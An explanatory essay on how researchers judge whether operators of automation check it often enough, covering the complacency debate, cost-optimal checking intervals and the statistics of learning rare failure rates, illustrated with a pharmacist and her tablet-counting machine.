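# Why benchmarks for checking automation need failure rates that operators cannot know

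## How operators came to be judged against an optimal rate of checking

A normative sampling benchmark is a rule for how often a person supervising an automated system should check it. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, use these benchmarks to decide whether an operator who missed a failure had been checking too rarely. The idea became prominent around 2000 in a dispute over the word "complacency". Accident investigators and psychologists had been calling operators complacent for about twenty years without agreeing on what a sufficiently attentive operator would have done.

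In a pharmacy where a machine counts tablets into bottles, the pharmacist can talk to customers and ring doctors about odd prescriptions, but she is still responsible for every bottle that leaves the counter. Now and then the machine puts 28 tablets into a bottle meant for 30, and she can find the error only by opening the bottle and counting. Doing so is a check, meaning one act of looking at an automated system's state or output to see whether it has failed. (Much of the literature calls this a sample, hence "sampling benchmark".) Each check takes a minute she could spend on other work. If she opens every bottle, the machine saves her no time, and if she opens none, every miscounted bottle reaches a customer. A benchmark is an attempt to specify the sensible rate between these extremes. Pilots using an autopilot are in much the same position, as are control-room staff using software that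 monitors a plant's temperatures and pressures.

People who write about such jobs have long worried that operators supervise reliable machines poorly. In 1981 the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener wrote that experience, training and knowledge bring on complacency, which leads crews to hurry through checklists and neglect their instruments. NASA defined complacency more formally as self-satisfaction that may lead to a loss of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Gemma Innes-Jones (2012), in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, collects these and several other definitions and finds little agreement among them. NASA's definition does not explain when an assumption is "unjustified". A pharmacist who has opened four hundred bottles and found every count correct will assume that the next one is correct too. Whether her assumption is justified depends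 on how much she can infer about the machine from four hundred correct bottles.

The label "complacency" also matters outside the laboratory, in accident investigation. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes how Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005. The branch identified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them, more than any other factor. In one near miss, at Bessacarr near Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back from its work along a line that was still open to trains. The team had made the same walk safely earlier that day, and all its members later agreed that complacency had played a part. They were not supervising a machine, but an operator of reliable automation reasons in the same way, expecting the next hour to be uneventful because the last one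 was. Aerossurance cautions that investigators may have used complacency as a convenient label.

### The experiment of 1993

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) turned this worry into a laboratory finding in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main condition, they had to steer by hand to follow a target, manage the aircraft's fuel and take responsibility for an engine display, all at the same time. An automatic routine monitored the display and detected most engine malfunctions, but the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

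The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed constant, either high (about 88%) or low (little more than half). For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, the two groups differed greatly in how well they supervised the routine. Participants with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while those with variable reliability caught 82%.

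Parasuraman and colleagues also tested the engine display by itself, with no steering or fuel management. Operators then detected nearly all the malfunctions, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see for anyone looking at the display, and the people who missed them in the three-task version were presumably looking at something else. In the researchers' interpretation, which gave the paper its title, constant reliability had made these operators complacent, so they took the engine display for granted and put their effort into the tasks they still had to do by hand.

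### Moray's objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that results of this kind did not show complacency, and Moray developed the argument further in a 2003 paper. They reasoned that an operator with several jobs cannot look at everything at once, since checking the engine display, for example, means looking away from the steering. An operator who divides glances well will give most of them to whatever changes quickly or fails often, and few to a system that is nearly always right. Even this operator will miss some failures that occur between glances, so a miss is not by itself evidence of bad monitoring.

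A pharmacist who opens one in three machine-filled bottles, picked at random, will catch about one miscount in three, however carefully she counts. Her detection score of 33% reflects how often she checks, but it can't be used alone to judge whether one bottle in three is too few. That depends on how long a count takes, how much harm a miscount does and how often the machine miscounts.

To show complacency, a researcher needs to know how often the person actually checked and how often someone doing the whole job as well as possible would have checked. The 1993 detection scores do not provide either figure. Moray called an operator who checks less often than this benchmark complacent, one who checks as often as it requires eutactic (from the Greek for "well ordered"), and one who checks more often sceptical. Scepticism is also a mistake, because a pharmacist who opens every bottle keeps customers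 waiting. All three terms describe how often an operator checks relative to the benchmark, not the operator's character.

Moray and Inagaki objected to what the word "complacent" implies about an operator's character. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie with the system's designer. If a designer gives someone three jobs and a display that almost never needs attention, and that person rarely checks the display, it is at least odd to start by examining the person's attitude.

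The single-task result from 1993 fits both complacency and Moray's explanation. A complacent person and a person who limits checking to leave time for other tasks would each do well with only one display to watch, because checking it takes no time from anything else. The gap between 33% detection under constant reliability and 82% under variable reliability is harder for Moray to explain. Some participants in the constant groups had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so by his reasoning they had good reason to check often. The variable group's routine had an average reliability between the two constant levels. If the failure rate alone had determined how often people checked, that group should have scored somewhere near the average of the constant groups, but it scored more than twice as high. Something besides the failure rate made these participants check the engine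 display more. Perhaps the changes in reliability gave them a reason to keep checking how well the routine was currently working.

The two scores show that participants detected more failures under one arrangement than the other. Without a benchmark for checking, though, the scores do not establish that the participants with constant reliability were complacent. They may have been, or they may have been eutactic, checking at the optimal rate, while the others were sceptical and looked at the engine display more often than was worthwhile.

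### Attempts to supply the missing comparison

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, took up the challenge for a simulation of the same type, with several flight tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, found the division with the lowest penalty, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty than this optimum, but their penalty fell over time. Complacency should have raised it, because a long spell of good performance would make operators laxer, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

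Surprisingly, their model also gave the same best rate of checking however reliable the automation was. This is hard to reconcile with Moray's premise that reliable automation should be checked less often, and with the usual cost formulas, in which a check is worth less when failures are rarer. Any such benchmark is only as good as the costs and probabilities used to calculate it, and two reasonable modellers can judge the same operator differently.

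Eye trackers have made it easier to measure the other missing quantity, how often people actually look. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports on 96 people who each watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The least reliable display was wrong six times as often as the most reliable, but participants divided their attention about equally among all three. Their success at catching failures also hardly varied with reliability, though it dropped under high workload. They overlooked the automation's misses, where it did not flag a real problem, about two and a half times as often as its false alarms.

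If the right rate of checking rises with the failure rate, equal attention cannot have been right for all three displays. Participants looked too little at the least reliable display, too much at the most reliable, or both. They may have been bad at allocating attention, or they may not have worked out which displays failed more often. Eye tracking alone cannot separate these two explanations.

### What Parasuraman and Manzey accepted and disputed

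Ten years after the critique, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and accepted the critique's central logical point. Under their working definition, which Innes-Jones sets out, complacency occurs when an operator monitors an automated system less often than some optimum and the shortfall has an observable effect on the system's performance, such as a malfunction that the operator fails to notice. The comparison with an optimum is Moray's. The requirement of an observable effect keeps something of the older approach, because it ties complacency to a bad result. A pharmacist who opened far too few bottles in a week when the machine made no mistakes would be complacent on Moray's scale, which is based only on her checking, but not under the 2010 definition.

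Parasuraman and Manzey did not accept that complacency was an artefact of careless labelling. In the studies they reviewed, it appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. They explained complacency mainly by where people look under load, and treated trust in the automation as one influence among several. This explanation is much closer to Moray's view than the word "self-satisfaction" was. The finding about experts does not settle the original question, because an expert who keeps missing failures despite practice may have a bad habit or may have settled on the rate of checking that the whole job calls for.

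Moray's idea of an optimal rate drew on work by John Senders, who studied people watching dials in the 1960s and borrowed the sampling theorem from communications engineering. The theorem states that an observer can reconstruct a fluctuating signal completely by sampling it at a little over twice the frequency of its fastest component. The faster a needle swings, the more often an observer must look at it, so anyone who knows the frequencies can calculate a benchmark. Parasuraman and Manzey also replied that researchers can know these frequencies in a laboratory, where they program the needles themselves, but that the frequencies are hard to compute elsewhere. SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, has the same reservation about air traffic control. It reports that some writers require evidence of undersampling before an observer calls anyone complacent, but that the optimum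 is very hard to define rigorously.

This is a fair complaint about Moray's method, but it applies equally to the 2010 definition. If nobody can compute the optimal rate of checking, nobody can tell whether an operator fell below it, so the second part of the definition cannot be applied. Innes-Jones concludes that the definition applies only where the optimal behaviour is known and someone can relate it to the system's performance, which rules out most of the accidents that investigators attribute to complacency. Some researchers have looked for a standard that does not require frequencies. Bahner and colleagues (2008), for example, measured whether people had looked at everything necessary to verify an automated diagnosis. Others would abandon the term "complacency". Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that it explains nothing, because its definitions only replace it with other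 terms of the same sort.

Innes-Jones proposes talking about risk instead, which helps separate two reasons a person might take too few precautions. The person may have underestimated the risk, or may have judged it correctly and been willing to run it. A pharmacist who opens few bottles may underestimate how often the machine miscounts, or may know how often it does and not be very concerned. A benchmark that only counts opened bottles does not distinguish between these cases.

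The first possibility exposes a difficulty that better modelling would not remove. The researcher knows how often the automation fails because she programmed the failures, but the participant has to estimate the rate from what has happened so far. In 1993 even the better routine missed about one malfunction in eight, so participants who noticed the failures could learn from them. But a pharmacist whose dispensing machine miscounts one bottle in 20,000 could open bottles for months without finding a bad one. A benchmark that uses the machine's actual failure rate compares her with someone who knows that rate, which she does not. It leaves open how often a person should check a machine when she has not been told its failure rate and has never seen it fail.

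## How the recommended rate of checking depends on the failure rate

Suppose for now that the pharmacist knows how often her machine miscounts, what a check costs, and what an uncaught miscount costs. She can then calculate a benchmark in a few lines and see how much it changes with the failure rate.

The calculation depends on how long a failure lasts. Checking a miscounted bottle is useless once the customer has left with it. A stuck temperature sensor in a control room keeps doing harm until somebody checks it, so even a late check is useful. Both are silent failures, which the operator learns of only by checking.

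### Checking case by case

Let p be the probability that the machine has miscounted a given bottle, L the loss if the customer takes it home, and c the cost of opening it and counting. The pharmacist can lose count herself, so let d be the probability that her check catches a miscount that is there. Opening the bottle then prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, and it is worth doing when

p × d × L > c.

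If her checks never miss, d equals 1 and the condition becomes p > c/L. The ratio c/L is the break-even failure rate, at which a check costs as much as the loss it is expected to prevent. If a check costs $2 and a miscount costs $2,000, the break-even rate is 1 in 1,000.

If the machine miscounts 1 bottle in 10,000, each unopened bottle carries an expected loss of 20 cents. Opening a bottle costs $2, so the pharmacist should open none. If the machine miscounts 1 in 100, the expected loss is $20 and she should open every bottle. In Moray's terms, a pharmacist who opens one bottle in ten is sceptical if she has the better machine and complacent if she has the worse one, although she behaves the same way in both cases.

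Factories have long used this threshold. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed it in 1986 for deciding whether to inspect incoming parts, and Michel Baudin defines it on his blog (2017) as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Deming thought that inspecting a sample from each batch wasted money. Under his rule, a factory should inspect every part if its suppliers' defect rate is above the threshold, and none if it is below.

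Deming's version leaves out d, which can matter as much as the failure rate. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, an older operations research note, includes the likelihood of detecting an existing failure in the decision. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a similar rule for people who hand work to an AI system. In their model, verifying is worthwhile when its cost is less than the probability of an AI error, times the probability of detecting it, times the value of a correction. A correction is worth less than the full loss because the worker has to redo the task and may get it wrong too.

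To show how to estimate these quantities, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's record on 38 diagnostic cases. The clinician alone matched the experts' diagnosis in 45% of cases, the AI alone in 37%, and the clinician using the AI in 39%. They inferred that the clinician had only a 0.093 probability of detecting an AI error. The estimate is fragile because the gap between 37% and 39% is a single case. If the pharmacist detected errors that rarely when counting, her break-even rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 93, and she would be right not to open many bottles that a more careful counter should open.

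### Checking at intervals

For a failure that lasts until someone notices it, the operator has to decide how long to wait between checks. Suppose that failures arrive at a rate of λ per hour, that each does damage D per hour until the operator discovers it, and that she checks every T hours at a cost of c. Her checks cost c/T per hour. A failure is about equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval and does damage of DT/2. The total cost per hour is therefore about

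c/T + λDT/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

T = √(2c/(λD)).

At this interval the operator loses as much to undetected failures as she spends on checks. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* derives the half-interval result the same way.

The formula is a good approximation only when failures are rare relative to the interval, meaning λT is much smaller than 1. If failures are common, the system is already broken for much of the time and can't break again during it. Failures also tend to begin early in the interval, so they last a little longer than half of it before the next check.

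In *New Approximate Solutions per Unit of Time for Periodically Checked Systems*, Rodrigues Dias (2006) considers a system that runs for 1,000 hours on average before it fails. A check costs 1 unit, and an undetected failure costs 20 units an hour. The simple formula gives an interval of 10 hours between checks, and his refined version, which also counts the time the system spends broken, gives 10.05. If a unit is one dollar, the operator pays 10 cents an hour for checks and loses an average of 10 cents an hour to undetected failures.

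The recommended rate of checking changes with the square root of the failure rate, so if failures become a hundred times as common, the operator should check ten times as often. The rate changes less sharply than in the jump from checking no bottles to checking every bottle, but more than in Bagheri and Jamieson's model, where the best rate of checking did not change with reliability.

The same pattern appears in work on AI agents. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers an agent whose work someone verifies every k steps, discarding the whole segment if it contains an error. If each step fails with probability ε and a check uses v times the resources of a step, completing n steps uses, on average, the resources of (n/k)(k + v)(1 − ε)^(−k) steps. When errors are rare, the k that minimizes this is close to √(v/ε). If a check uses the same resources as a step, the best interval is about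 10 steps when one step in 100 fails, and about 100 steps when one in 10,000 does. The factor of 2 is absent here because an error anywhere in a segment loses the whole segment.

### What it costs to use the wrong failure rate

An operator who assumes the wrong failure rate will choose the wrong checking interval, but the mistake often does little harm. The table shows what happens when operators assume other failure rates for Rodrigues Dias's system, which actually fails once in 1,000 hours.

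| Believed failure rate | Interval chosen | Checks, per hour | Damage, per hour | Total, per hour | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| once in 10 hours | 1 hour | $1.00 | $0.01 | $1.01 | 5.05 |
| once in 100 hours | 3.2 hours | $0.32 | $0.03 | $0.35 | 1.74 |
| once in 1,000 hours (correct) | 10 hours | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 | 1.00 |
| once in 10,000 hours | 32 hours | $0.03 | $0.32 | $0.35 | 1.74 |
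| once in 100,000 hours | 100 hours | $0.01 | $1.00 | $1.01 | 5.05 |

Using a failure rate that is wrong by a factor of k, in either direction, multiplies the minimum cost by (√k + 1/√k)/2. Using double or half the true rate adds only 6%. Mistakes about c or D have the same effect, because the interval depends only on c/(λD).

Inventory planners have known about this for decades, because a shop deciding how much stock to order faces the same trade-off. Larger orders save on deliveries but take up more storage space. Kim, Hwang and Kim, in *A Study on EOQ Model Involving Estimate Errors*, measure a mistaken order by the ratio of its cost to the lowest possible cost, and the multiplier above is that ratio applied to checking. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* describes the model as well known to be "somewhat insensitive" to the quantity ordered. Rodrigues Dias found the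 same tolerance when he compared his approximate intervals with exact ones. In one case, an interval that was 13.6% too long increased the cost by 0.6%.

Under the case-by-case rule, a mistake about the failure rate costs nothing unless the true and believed rates lie on opposite sides of break-even. The pharmacist then checks every bottle when she should check none, or none when she should check every one. Suppose her machine miscounts 1 bottle in 100, but she believes the figure is 1 in 1,100, just below break-even. She opens no bottles and loses an average of $20 on each, when checking would have cost $2. Her error by a factor of 11 makes her pay ten times the minimum, whereas in the interval model the same error would less than double the cost.

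The rule is also brittle near break-even, where a trivial change in the failure rate reverses the recommendation. At 1 miscount in 990 she should open every bottle, and at 1 in 1,010 she should open none, yet the wrong choice at either rate costs her only about two cents a bottle. Near break-even, then, whether a researcher calls someone complacent or sceptical depends on a difference in the failure rate that has almost no practical importance.

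The two models differ in this way because of what each further check adds. Every bottle from the same machine has the same chance of being wrong, so if opening one is worthwhile, opening all of them is. When a failure persists, each extra check is worth less than the one before, because it shortens a gap that earlier checks have already shortened. Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast in delegating work to an AI. In their basic model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate all or nothing, and a slight change in ability can switch it from one to the other. When they added a cost that grows with the square of that share, partial delegation became the best choice for some workers.

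A forgiving benchmark is less useful for judging operators, because people can depart from it a long way without doing much harm. In the 2019 eye-tracking study, people looked about equally at displays whose failure rates differed by up to a factor of six. If failures on those displays were equally harmful and lasted until someone looked, the interval model would recommend looking at the worst display about 2.4 times as often as at the best. But dividing the same total number of looks equally would have caused only about 12% more damage from undetected failures than following that recommendation.

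### Why only the expected rate matters for a single decision

So far the operator has had a single estimate of the failure rate, correct or not. More often, she will think that several rates are possible. Neither model supports checking more as a precaution when she is unsure of the rate.

In both cases, the expected cost is linear in the failure rate. The expected loss from an unopened bottle is p × L, so if the pharmacist is unsure of p, her expected loss is L times the probability-weighted mean of p. For any fixed interval T, the cost c/T + λDT/2 is linear in λ, so averaging over the possible values of λ replaces λ with its mean. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) concluded more generally, using failures of nuclear power plants as his example, that a decision made without further information has to use the mean of the uncertain probability rather than the median, which others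 had suggested.

The recommendation can depend on whether the pharmacist uses the mean or the median failure rate. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her machine is sound and miscounts 1 bottle in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it is faulty and miscounts 1 in 100. If she used the median, 1 in 10,000, she would open no bottles. But the mean is 1.09 in 1,000, so each unopened bottle carries an expected loss of $2.18, and she should open it. A colleague who knew for certain that the rate was 1.09 in 1,000 would have an equally strong reason to open it.

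Uncertainty about the failure rate therefore calls for more checking only when it raises the mean. This happens easily with rare failures, because people tend to express their doubts about them in multiples. Someone who says "1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten" may consider 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely. The mean of these is about 1 in 2,700, nearly four times the middle figure.

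A similar mistake is easy to make with the interval model, because reliability figures are often given as the average time before a failure. Suppose a system is equally likely to be one that fails every 100 hours or one that fails every 10,000. Its expected time to failure is 5,050 hours, but its mean failure rate is about one failure per 198 hours. The correct input to the formula is the mean rate, and using the expected time to failure instead would make the interval five times too long.

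Linearity holds only if losses add up, so that two miscounts do twice as much harm as one. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, study safety-critical systems that must go their whole service life without failing. They show that a wider spread around the same mean failure probability lowers the risk of any failure in such systems. If a machine is certain to miscount 1 bottle in 1,000, the chance of filling 1,000 bottles without a miscount is 37%. If it is equally likely to be perfect or to miscount 2 in 1,000, the chance rises to 57%. The expected number of miscounts is one either way, but the uncertain machine's miscounts come in clusters. If the pharmacy would lose its licence after several miscounts, clustering would be a reason for more caution.

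The result also leaves out what an operator can learn about the machine from checking. A pharmacist with thousands of bottles still to fill might open some of the early ones to find out which kind of machine she has, and the value of this does depend on how uncertain she is.

### Three quantities that people call "the failure rate"

Even a pharmacist with an exact failure rate for her machine could put the wrong number into either formula. Manufacturers usually quote the average rate over all cases, but she needs the rate of failures that her check would catch among bottles like the one in front of her.

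Suppose that one bottle in fifty holds tablets that tend to stick together, and that the machine miscounts 1 in 100 of these bottles but only 1 in 10,000 of the rest. She should open every bottle of the sticky tablets and leave the others shut. If she went by the average failure rate, about 1 in 3,400, she would open none, because that rate is well below break-even. The case-by-case rule can thus recommend checking some cases and not others, provided that the operator can tell which ones are risky.

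Risky cases can be hard to identify. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the errors of a model in which nine AI agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent normally errs 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they all rely on the same bad evidence and each errs 90% of the time. The majority is wrong in 11.75% of all cases and in 24.28% of the unanimous ones. A supervisor who checked only the close votes would miss the errors in the unanimous ones. When the supervisor could check about a quarter of the cases, checking close votes left 9.98% of verdicts wrong, which was worse than checking at random (9.41%). Choosing the cases where a check would remove the most error left 6.73% wrong. But when the agents erred 80% of the time on bad evidence, checking close votes was the best policy, so the supervisor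 needs to know a good deal about how the agents fail.

A check may also miss some failures however carefully someone performs it. Counting tablets won't reveal that the machine has dispensed the wrong drug, so a published error rate that includes wrong drugs overstates what counting can prevent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to review food-assistance payments in the United States. Raising the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error from 80% to 100% does not reduce the types of error it cannot detect. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models a chain of AI agents in which a check can intercept only errors inherited from an earlier step. If each step introduces a new error in 10% of cases, a check that catches every inherited error still leaves 10% of the outputs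 wrong.

Anand and Singh also give a rule for choosing between checks of different quality, which is that a more expensive check is worthwhile only if the additional failures it catches justify the extra cost. Suppose the pharmacist can weigh a bottle for 20 cents and catch 80% of miscounts. If the machine miscounts 1 bottle in 1,000, weighing prevents $1.60 of expected loss per bottle. Counting instead would prevent another 40 cents of loss but cost another $1.80. Once she has a scale, counting is worth the extra cost only if the machine miscounts more than about 1 bottle in 220. A benchmark that ignored the scale could therefore penalize her for correctly leaving bottles unopened.

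Researchers who calculate benchmarks usually take all this as given. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* points out that finding the exact best interval requires knowing how failures are distributed over time. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a criterion for assigning failure detection to a person or a machine, and the criterion requires the prior probability of failure. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) assumes that the AI's pattern of errors is known, but adds that in practice it must generally be estimated from cases that a person has verified. The pharmacist's verified cases are the bottles she has opened. If she opens one in ten at random, and one in fifty holds the sticky tablets, she will fill 50,000 bottles, on average, for every miscount she finds in a bottle of sticky tablets.

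## What an operator's own experience can reveal about rare failures

A pharmacist who has opened 400 machine-filled bottles and found every count correct has learned something about her machine. To work out how much, let p again be the probability that the machine miscounts a bottle, so that it fills one correctly with probability 1 − p. If the bottles are independent, meaning that one miscount makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n opened bottles are correct is

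(1 − p)^n.

A machine that miscounts 1 bottle in 100 would get through 400 bottles without an error only 1.8% of the time, so the pharmacist can be fairly sure hers is better than that. But a machine that miscounts 1 in 1,000 would do so 67% of the time, and one that miscounts 1 in 10,000 would do so 96% of the time. Her break-even rate is 1 in 1,000, so after 400 bottles without an error she still can't tell whether opening them is worthwhile.

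### The rule of three

She can turn the clean run into an upper bound by asking how high the failure rate could be before such a run became surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" They stated that if none of n patients suffers an event, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most 3 in n (quoted in Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). The approximation is good even for fairly small samples. After 20 patients without an event, it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with the exact figure of 14%.

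The rule is useful because, as *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out, the usual approximate methods do not work when nobody has observed an event. The textbook margin of error is proportional to √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed frequency and n is the number of cases. If f is zero, the margin is also zero, which would wrongly imply that 20 cases without a failure prove the machine never fails.

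Being "95% confident" that the failure rate is below the bound means that a machine with any higher rate would have produced at least one failure by now more than 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a blood-vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death. The upper bounds on the injury rate ranged from 0.4% to 12%, so a surgeon relying on the smallest series could not rule out such an injury in about one operation in eight.

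The pharmacist's 400 bottles give her a bound of 1 in 133, more than seven times the break-even rate. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, she needs 3,000 clean bottles. To support one below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000, which would take 2.4 years if she opened 50 bottles a day and worked 250 days a year. Even 30,000 bottles would not be enough if one of them were miscounted. A machine that miscounts 1 bottle in 20,000, half the rate she is trying to rule out, would get through 30,000 bottles without an error only 22% of the time.

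To bring the bound down to the break-even rate c/L, she needs 3L/c clean checks, which at c each cost 3L in total. So to show by her own checking that checking is not worthwhile, she has to spend as much as three undetected miscounts would cost her, which is $6,000 here. If a miscount cost $2 million, she would need three million clean bottles, or 240 years of work. The more an operator would lose from a failure, the harder it is for her to learn from her own records that she can safely stop checking.

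Failure rates are much easier to learn in the laboratory. In the 1993 experiment, a participant who closely followed 24 malfunctions with the better routine would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss.

### Why the upper bound is not an estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue against using the upper bound 3/n as a cautious guess at the failure rate. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissues show up on a scan) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of 167 patients had a reaction. A doctor who took the observed frequency of zero as the new agent's rate would switch to it, while one who took the upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, would avoid it.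 But the report gives almost no evidence about which agent is safer, because the old agent would also cause no reactions among 167 patients 78% of the time.

The pharmacist faces the same choice of figures. If she uses 3/400 in the case-by-case rule, the expected loss from each unopened bottle is $15, so she should open them all. If she uses zero, she should open none.

A high estimate of the failure rate is also not always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negative results before her. The disorder affects about 1 child in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate were at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, Casey would have had only about a 2% chance of having the disorder. If the rate were zero, she would certainly have had it. Winkler and colleagues chose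 a rate between the two, which put her chance at about 5%, but they needed information from outside the test's record to choose it.

### After the first failures

Once the pharmacist has found some miscounts, she can estimate the failure rate as well as bound it. The number of failures in a run varies by about the square root of the number expected, so after k failures the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√k, or 50% after four failures and 10% after a hundred. If her machine miscounts 1 bottle in 10,000, she will have to open a million bottles, on average, to find a hundred miscounts, which would take her 80 years at 50 bottles each working day.

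The shortcut is too crude for very small k. A pharmacist who has found one miscount in 10,000 bottles might estimate the rate at 1 in 10,000, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

How many failures she needs to see depends on what she has to decide. Four may be enough to set the interval between checks on a system whose failures persist, since an estimate of the failure rate that is off by a factor of two adds only 6% to the cost. Under the case-by-case rule, she only needs to know whether the failure rate is above or below break-even. She can find this out quickly if the machine is very bad. If it miscounts 1 bottle in 100, she has a 95% chance of finding a miscount within 300 bottles, or six days' checks.

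### Why most small samples look too good

Suppose that 100 pharmacists each open 20 bottles, and that all their machines miscount 1 bottle in 100. On average, 82 of the pharmacists find no miscount, and the other 18 observe a frequency of at least 5%. The average over all 100 is 1%, which is the true rate, but no individual pharmacist can observe 1%, because a single miscount in 20 bottles is already 5%.

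All 100 pharmacists have counted correctly, but 82 have observed a failure rate below the true one, and 18 have observed a rate at least five times too high. Suppose each pharmacist takes her observed frequency as the failure rate and applies the case-by-case rule, with break-even at 1 in 1,000. The 82 stop opening bottles and the 18 open every one. A researcher who knew that the true rate was 1 in 100 would call the 82 complacent and the 18 eutactic, although the two groups differ only in luck.

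Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) discuss this effect in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They measure how lopsided the distribution of counts is by its skewness, which for N cases is

(1 − 2p)/√(Np(1 − p)).

The skewness is positive whenever p is below one half, and for a rare event it grows as N or p gets smaller. With a miscount rate of 1 in 100, it is 2.2 for 20 bottles and 0.2 for 2,000. At 2,000 bottles, nearly as many pharmacists would find more than the expected 20 miscounts as would find fewer.

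Wulff and colleagues conclude that, for any finite sample, most people will see a rare outcome less often than its probability implies. This is a little too strong, because failures come in whole numbers. In 190 bottles from the same machine, the expected number of miscounts is 1.9, but 57% of pharmacists would find two or more. The conclusion does hold for the rarest failures, because an operator whose expected number of failures is below about 0.7 is more likely than not to have seen none.

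People often take samples this small even when more sampling would take only time. Wulff and colleagues pooled choice experiments in which people could try out two gambles for as long as they liked. People made a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome.

### Silent failures and the share of cases checked

A pharmacist notices when a dispensing machine jams, so she learns about jams from every bottle, whether or not she checks it. But she can't detect a miscount without opening the bottle, so only the bottles she opens count towards n, however many the machine has filled.

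The table shows what she can expect from 10,000 bottles if the machine miscounts 1 in 1,000, so that about ten bottles are wrong.

| Share of bottles opened | Bottles opened | Miscounts found, on average | Chance of finding none | Upper bound if she finds none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 1 in 1,667 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 333 |
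| 2% | 200 | 0.2 | 82% | 1 in 67 |

A pharmacist who opens half of the 10,000 bottles the machine fills will almost certainly find mistakes. One who opens 2% will probably find none, even though about ten miscounted bottles have gone home with customers. She may feel that she has experience of all 10,000 bottles when she has checked only 200. She is the most likely to score as complacent on a benchmark based on the true failure rate, but also the least likely to have seen any reason to check more.

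Many failures are only partly silent. If one customer in ten counts the tablets and complains about a shortage, the pharmacist will hear about one of the ten miscounts on average, as much as she would learn by opening 1,000 bottles herself. But to use the complaints as evidence, she has to know roughly what share of customers complain. If she assumes they all do, she will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten.

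### How a low estimate can sustain itself

If the pharmacist picks bottles at random, the observed frequency of miscounts matches the true rate on average, whether she opens 2% of the bottles or half. It becomes biased when the number she opens depends on what she has already found.

The 100 pharmacists described earlier each opened 20 bottles from machines that miscount 1 in 100. Suppose the 82 who found nothing relax and open only 10 more, while the 18 who found a miscount are alarmed and open 200 more. The average of their observed frequencies falls from 1% before this second round to 0.53% after it, although everyone has picked bottles at random and done the arithmetic correctly.

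Bad luck wears off faster than good luck because people who overestimate the failure rate gather the evidence that corrects them, while people who underestimate it do not. The first 20 bottles make up two-thirds of a relaxed pharmacist's evidence, so her lucky start still dominates her estimate. They make up only one-eleventh of an alarmed pharmacist's evidence, so the later bottles soon dilute her exaggerated estimate of 5%.

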